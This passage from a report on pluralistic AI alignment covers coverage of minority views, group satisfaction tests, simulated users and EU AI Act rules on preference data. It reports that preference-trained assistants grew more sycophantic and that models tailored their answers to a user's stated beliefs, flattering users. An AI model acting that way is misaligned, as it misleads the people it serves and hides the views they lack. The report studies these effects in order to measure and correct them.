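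The two ways of counting can give the same answer very different scores. On gun control, the researchers found six views. An answer that represented only two of them, the largest, held by 61% of participants, and another held by 5%, would score 33% if every view counted equally and 66% if each view were weighted by its number of holders. A developer worried about erasing minority views needs the unweighted score and a list of the views that the answer missed. Neither score measures validity, so the developer has to check that separately.

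A bland centrist answer can look neutral while representing almost no one's views. Among the seven models with ratings of political slant, those that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer views (a correlation of −0.41), though seven models are too few to establish a trend.

Coverage also depends on what users reveal about themselves. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' open-ended answers with the claims people made in real discussions, and reports that the models covered fewer of those claims when given information about the user's beliefs. A developer should ask each contested question twice, first with no information about the user and then with a sentence such as "I'm a religious person." If the second answer leaves out a majority view that the first included, the assistant is flattering M's members instead of informing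 them.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring coverage for the groups on the developer's list by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each considers relevant or defensible. The developer could then calculate coverage separately for group M, and a stereotype about M would count only if real members supported it.

### Steering to a group, and matching a population

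Steering is again measured by how much closer the assistant comes to M's real answers when asked for M's perspective. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that the improvement persists when the request is reworded, and that the request changes little on questions where M and the majority agree. The second check helps detect an assistant that has learned a caricature of M, such as one that brings up religious duty when members of M ask unrelated technical questions.

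The developer should know which of M's views the assistant won't express. *POW* (2025) gave models political roles and tested which positions they would argue for. Most would not, or could not, argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for positions that were both socially liberal and economically right-wing. Successive versions of Meta's Llama accepted a wider range, up to 50% of the positions. A refusal isn't always a fault, since some positions have no claim to protection.

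An assistant that should reproduce a population's answers needs a measure of how far two sets of shares differ. A common one is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × (sum of the differences between the shares, ignoring signs)

The distance between the group's answers and the model's is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common. A low distance can hide the loss of a minority's answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group chooses three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while the model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten prefers. A developer should report the share of each uncommon answer as well as the distance.

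Training can reduce such distances. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on the shares of Americans who gave each answer to opinion questions. On new questions, a related measure of distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13, compared with 0.17 when Jo only adjusted the randomness of the untrained model's output. When Jo trained the model on answers to open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, the total variation distance on new questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and the model became worse at creative tasks. This was one very small model, so larger ones may not have the same side effects.

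Testing open-ended answers also requires many samples. If training has turned a 60–40 split into 98.3–1.7, a developer who generates 16 answers has only a 24% chance of seeing B at least once. For a 95% chance, they would need 175 answers. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* describes a way to measure how much of the range of human answers such samples cover, without defining groups or opinions in advance. This could help the developer find people missing from their list.

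### Whether each group is satisfied

An assistant can pass any of these tests and still give advice that people dislike, so the developer should also ask members of each group to compare its answers with another assistant's. The simplest measure is the share of each group that prefers the trained assistant's answers, reported as both the average and the lowest share across groups.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. The researchers recruited 23,404 people from 22 groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once, on a subject they chose, and said which was better. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political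 groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so chance could easily move them a few places. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone wouldn't explain why age stood out. A developer who listed only race and politics would have missed the largest difference. Because people chose their own subjects, the results mostly reflect everyday requests and might not show M's dissatisfaction on contested prompts. Participants called 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety a tie.

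### Training models on different groups' ratings

These tests compare finished assistants whose developers made many different choices. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the human ratings and kept the rest of the training the same. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Many of the answers were offensive because they came from an older model without safety training.

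Men rated answers 18% lower for toxicity than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher on this measure than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. Participants also disagreed a lot within each group, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

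Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train seven models of different sizes on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than answers from models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The researchers describe these differences as about 3 to 5 percentage points, so the choice of raters does affect the assistant's answers, but the effect is small.

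The experiment shows that the groups' ratings lead to different models, but not that White raters produce a more emotionally aware assistant. GPT-4o mini did the scoring, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, Black participants may value a kind of emotional awareness that it scores lower. Nobody asked members of each group which model they preferred, so we don't know whether each group would be happier with its own.

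How the researchers handled disagreement had much larger effects. The next table shows how much training reduced the toxicity score for each of five ways of preparing the same ratings.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 0.146 |
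| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the advantage could come from having about three times as much data. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so discarding the minority's ratings must matter too. The unanimous set did badly at least partly because it was very small, since people disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers.

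However, the larger fall in toxicity doesn't show that the trained models served any minority better, because someone who thought an answer was harmless may regard the extra caution as a loss. The result is still a good reason to keep individual ratings, which a developer needs anyway to count M's labels separately.

Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than yes-or-no ratings. Preference labels may have the same weakness as yes-or-no ratings, since they also record only a choice between two options. Training to reduce toxicity and improve emotional awareness together lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when toxicity was the only goal, and did not improve emotional awareness any further. Group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt, produced only about an eighth of the 0.159 reduction on the same data.

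### PRISM-X: the people who gave the labels judge the result

Kirk and colleagues went back to the people who had supplied the labels. For PRISM-X, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned after two years to compare four assistants without knowing which was which. All but some versions of the last used the same small Llama model:

- a generic version, with only Meta's own training;
- a version with further training on the PRISM participants' pooled labels;
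- a personalized version, which also learned a short code for each participant from that person's earlier choices;
- a version whose prompt described the participant, using either demographic details or a profile written by GPT-4o.

Each participant held four sets of conversations: one on anything they liked, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw all four answers and picked the best. They then talked to every assistant for at least two minutes in total. Afterwards, they ranked and rated the assistants and said how much they would pay for each.

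| Assistant | Picked as best opening answer | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Training on pooled labels | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training improved ratings three-quarters as much as personalized training did, and the final rankings of the two were statistically indistinguishable. Kirk and colleagues had expected that training on people who want contradictory things might make the assistant worse for each of them, but found no sign of this. They suggest that people share many preferences, and that the pooled model can learn what people who ask certain kinds of question tend to like. Such learning would help M's members only when their questions differ from other people's, and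 the woman asking about her widowed father may use the same words as anyone else.

This evidence for training on diverse human labels is encouraging, but it only shows averages. The personalized assistant's 1.5-point lead could mean that everyone lost 1.5 points under pooled training, or that 15% of people lost 10 points each and the rest lost nothing. To find out which, a developer would have to compare the two assistants within each group, on contested subjects.

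Descriptions in the prompt did poorly, which adds to the evidence against steering by identity, although much of the shortfall came from shorter answers. The researchers used fairly small models and simple prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. Human labels also seem to keep their value for some time. When participants were shown what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences.

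Length also explains part of the trained assistants' success. Their opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic assistant, and each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being picked by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled assistant's advantage over the generic one, but the personalized assistant kept a clear advantage.

Training also made the assistants more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users and avoided disagreeing with them. GPT-5.4 scored each trait from 1 to 10, and after training, sycophancy rose by 0.50, attempts to build a personal relationship by 0.63 and the specificity of answers by 0.46. Participants gave higher ratings to assistants with more of any of these traits. If those associations are causal, specificity added about 2.2 points to an average rating, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7.

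A satisfaction test therefore rewards some behavior that may harm people over time. It could also make erasure harder to notice. A member of M who mentions her religion may get warm agreement and rate the assistant highly, while members who don't mention it still get the majority's answer. Measuring coverage alongside satisfaction would help reveal this.

### Simulated users

Tests with real people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the users. Kirk and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and stated values and preferences. The simulated user ranked the real participant's conversations in one version and had its own conversations in the other.

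| | Correlation with people's overall scores for the four assistants | Picked the same favorite as the participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| Participant's own ratings compared with their rankings | – | 68.8% |
| Guessing | – | 25% |

The simulations almost perfectly reproduced how people as a whole judged the assistants, but predicted individual preferences little better than chance. The two results are compatible. If 80% of the majority and 30% of M prefer one assistant to another, 72.5% of all users prefer it. A simulation that gives every user a 72.5% chance of preferring it would match the overall result exactly, but would wrongly show M preferring an assistant that most of its members like less.

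Simulated users also avoided some of the subjects where erasing minority views matters most. Human participants raised abortion, immigration and the conflict between Israel and Palestine, while simulated users kept to safer debates such as remote work. The order of the assistants also strongly affected simulated users' rankings. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first assistant best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. In human conversations, sycophancy from either side led to more from the other. When simulated users became more sycophantic, the assistants became less sycophantic, so a simulated test could miss the escalation that occurs with people.

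GPT-4o is an old model, and researchers have since developed better ways of simulating people. But automating the coverage test has a similar problem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how well represented each person would feel by a model's answer, given that person's written view and ratings of the other models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

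When the researchers replaced one model's human ratings at a time with Gemini's predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores, however, gives a correlation of only about 0.26 and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first.

Automated tests are good enough to discard weak versions of an assistant during development. The decision about whether the assistant serves minority group M should rest on how M's members judge its answers to contested prompts, shown in shuffled order.

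### Comparing human and AI labels directly

The most direct test of whether AI feedback can replace human labels would train two assistants from the same starting model, using the same preference pairs and training method, but with human labels for one and AI labels for the other. Members of each group would then compare the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant gave which.

Lee and colleagues made the closest comparison, but they pooled the evaluators' judgments. Ding and colleagues looked at the worst-served personas, but those personas were synthetic. Neither Ali and colleagues nor PRISM-X trained an assistant on AI labels.

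The missing comparison wouldn't need a large panel. If members of M favored the assistant trained on human labels in 60% of their judgments, 194 independent judgments would give an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from a tie. With 20 comparisons per person and the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, the developer would need about 560 judgments from 28 members of M. Training the two assistants and collecting a full set of human labels would cost far more than the panel.

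With a weak penalty, both assistants would give M's members answer A, so the members would have no reason to prefer either. The developer could conclude from this tie that switching to AI labels had not made M worse off, but not that M was well served. To test that, the developer could add a third assistant trained only on labels from M. If M's members clearly preferred it to both of the others, the first two were serving M poorly because of the pooling of labels or the strength of the optimization, and going back to human labelers would not fix the problem.

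## What European law asks about bias in preference data

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will make some of them compulsory, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 10 of the Act regulates the data that companies use to build these systems. It covers labeling and bias but doesn't mention labels made by AI, so applying it to AI feedback is partly a matter of interpretation.

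The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

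One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. So no official standard yet specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

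Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether retraining an assistant on new preference labels is a significant change.

### Which assistants the duties cover

The duties fall on the provider, the company or other body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A preference dataset is not an AI system, so publishing one like PRISM creates no duties under Article 10. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. A laboratory can freely experiment with AI labels, but if it sells a high-risk system trained on them, it must show that the data met the requirements.

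A general chat assistant is not on the Annex III list, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could still lead to one being classified as high-risk. Under the draft, if a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost any purpose and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law. If the Court agreed with the draft, Article 10 could apply to the preference data used to train a general chat assistant.

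A company can also become the provider of a system that someone else built. An employer that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking applicants changes the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including those about preference labels it has never seen. The original provider must then supply documentation and explain known limitations, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer could be responsible for labels it has no right to inspect.

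### Article 10 applied to AI labels

The Act defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters" (quoted from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act). Preference labels clearly fit this definition in direct preference optimization, which uses them to adjust the assistant itself. With a reward model, the labels train the reward model and its scores train the assistant, so a provider might argue that the labels never trained the system it sells. That argument looks weak, because Article 10 covers the data on which a provider bases a system's development. A human panel's labels can also count as testing data, which has to meet the same criteria as training data.

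**Labeling.** A provider must manage operations including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended article. The wording doesn't depend on who or what supplies the labels, so it covers AI labels. Good management would presumably include recording the labeler's version and instructions, but the article doesn't specify this.

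The provider must set out its assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". An AI label records which answer one model favored, so a provider that treats it as a user's preference must state that assumption. The article doesn't expressly require evidence for the assumption, though comparing the AI labels with a human panel's would be the obvious way to support it.

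The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The quoted phrase could cover AI feedback, since one model's outputs become another's training data. It more naturally describes a system whose own decisions shape the data it later receives, such as one that directs police patrols using data from earlier patrols. The duty to examine the data applies under either reading.

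Article 10 requires the provider to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it identifies. The article prescribes no method and sets no threshold. Changing the labeler, having people relabel some pairs or correcting the training loss could all qualify.

**Representativeness.** The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people in relation to whom the provider intends the system to be used. For a recruitment tool, these are mainly the applicants, not the recruiters who type the prompts. The article doesn't specify whether the preference labels must be representative too. Read literally, it could allow a dataset of 10,000 CVs that resemble those of the expected applicants, even if a single AI labeler judged every pair. A stricter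 reading would require labels that are supposed to represent recruiters' preferences to be representative of recruiters.

The requirement to remove errors could harm group M. A provider who assumes that every preference pair has one correct answer could delete M's labels for answer B and call the result cleaner data. If the provider states the assumption that labels measure preferences, a sincere choice of B is not an error. The provider should therefore decide what the labels measure before cleaning them.

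### The separate rules for general-purpose models

Large language models that can perform many different tasks come under another chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires their providers to document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Annex XI, the documentation should include the origin of the data, how the provider selected and cleaned them and, where applicable, the methods used to detect identifiable biases.

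These rules require providers to describe such methods, but not to carry out an examination like the one in Article 10. A provider could comply without comparing its AI labels with the preferences of different groups. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines to include serious effects on fundamental rights across the EU market. This duty could cover large-scale discrimination, but it doesn't specifically require checking preference labels.

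### Recruiting a panel by ethnicity or religion

To check AI labels against the preferences of an ethnic or religious group, a developer has to know which panel members belong to it. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing this information unless a specific exception applies. The prohibition covers data on ethnic origin, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not age, gender or education. Dividing a panel by age is therefore legally much simpler than dividing it by religion. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) analyzes Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, an earlier attempt to resolve this conflict between data protection and non-discrimination.

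The Omnibus replaced that provision with Article 4a and extended it. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers of other AI systems and models, including general assistants, may do the same if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. For this second group, the article "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare before the high-risk duties begin.

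Article 4a sets six conditions, all of which must be met:

- The provider can't do the job effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data".
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and strong security protects the data, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the provider documents it.
- Other parties do not receive or see the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
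- The provider records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition should be easier to meet for a panel than for some other tests. Identity prompts are unreliable, so a provider has good grounds for saying that simulated members of M would not be an adequate substitute for real ones, though it should still run a small comparison on its own task. But a developer who wants to know whether a labeler marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names can invent the CVs and change the names. Since this can be done without data on anyone's ethnicity, it wouldn't justify collecting that data.

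Measuring M's preferences requires real members of M, but Article 4a allows sensitive data only for certain kinds of bias, and losing a preference may not be one of them. Discrimination clearly is, but synthetic data can reveal some of it. The legal case for the panel is stronger if the developer can explain how the labels might lead to worse treatment of M's members.

The other conditions also affect how a panel works. Developers often recruit through an outside platform that already has each person's ethnicity on record, and it is unclear from the article whether a contractor working for the provider is one of the "other parties" who must not have access. The ban on sharing would rule out publishing the panel's data with each person's religion attached. To invite the same people back after two years, as Kirk and colleagues did, the provider would have to justify keeping their data that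 long.

Explicit consent is another exception in data protection law, and it suits paid volunteers better than job applicants, who may feel unable to refuse. It is less clear whether a provider of a high-risk system that relies on consent must also meet Article 4a's conditions when it uses the data to look for bias, so meeting both sets of requirements is safer.

### A recruitment assistant trained on AI labels

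Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose model to read CVs and recommend whom to interview. For each CV, the model writes two assessments, and an AI labeler chooses the better one. The company trains the model on these labels and sells it to employers.

Annex III covers this use. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's guide to the draft guidelines, notes that the employment category includes filtering CVs and evaluating candidates, and that having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself change the classification. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the key question is whether the system materially influences employment decisions. This system probably does, so the duties would apply from December 2027.

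To test for discrimination, the company makes two versions of each of 1,000 CVs, one with a name common in the majority and the other with one common in an ethnic minority. For each version, the labeler chooses between an assessment that recommends an interview and one that recommends rejection. It favors an interview for 600 of the CVs with majority names and 520 of those with minority names. Switching from the majority name to the minority name turns 120 interviews into rejections and 40 rejections into interviews. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

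A human panel might not reveal this problem, because recruiters may share the bias. Going back to human labels would then preserve it. The company could instead remove names before labeling, repeat the test, and look for other clues to ethnicity, such as schools or languages.

The provider would need records like these. The Act sets the subjects the records must cover, but much of the detail is an interpretation of what those subjects mean for AI labels.

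| Record | Provision |
| --- | --- |
| Where the CVs and assessments came from, and the original purpose of any personal data | Article 10(2)(b) |
| The labeler's version and instructions, the order of the answers, and which pairs people labeled instead | Article 10(2)(c) |
| What a label is supposed to measure, with any evidence from a panel | Article 10(2)(d) |
| The number of CVs by occupation, country and language, compared with the expected applicants | Article 10(2)(e), 10(3) and 10(4) |
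| Each bias test, with results and margins of error by group | Article 10(2)(f) |
| The corrections made, and the results of repeating the tests | Article 10(2)(g) |
| Groups with too little data to test, and how the provider will fill the gaps | Article 10(2)(h) |
| Why any sensitive data was necessary, who had access and when the provider deleted it | Article 4a(1) |
| A written agreement on information and technical access with the supplier of the original model | Article 25(4) |

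The last record matters because the original model has already had preference training, and the company may know nothing about the labels used. The agreement should cover what the supplier will disclose about them. It is less certain whether the company also needs an agreement with the AI labeler's supplier. Article 25(4) applies to tools and services "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, and the labeler helps to make the assistant without becoming part of it. A written agreement would still be sensible, since the company can't document a labeler whose supplier changes it without notice.

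### Discrimination and erasure

Discrimination law mainly covers how people are treated, rather than erasure, which concerns whose preferences an assistant learns. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral practice that puts people with that trait at a particular disadvantage, without adequate justification. An employer that followed the recommendations in the name test could be discriminating directly, even if no recruiter's preference had been erased.

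A minority's preference can also disappear from the labels without the provider breaking any rule. Suppose 15% of recruiters prefer assessments written as prose, the rest prefer a list of scores, and the labeler always chooses the list. If applicants fare equally well under both formats, the provider has probably complied with the law.

Some cases involve both. If the labeler always rejects assessments that credit voluntary work in a religious congregation, it erases the preference of recruiters who value such work. It may also put religious applicants at a disadvantage. Whether that is indirect discrimination depends on how large the disadvantage is and whether the employer can justify ignoring the experience.

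The woman asking a general assistant about her widowed father would have a much weaker case. She gets the same answer as everyone else. The EU's directive against religious discrimination covers employment, not consumer services, although national laws may go further. If the assistant counted as high-risk, its provider would have to look for biases that harm fundamental rights, including freedom of religion. But she remains free to follow her religion, so it would be hard to argue that one-sided advice had violated that freedom. The majority members who prefer answer B would have an even weaker case, because they share no trait that discrimination law protects.
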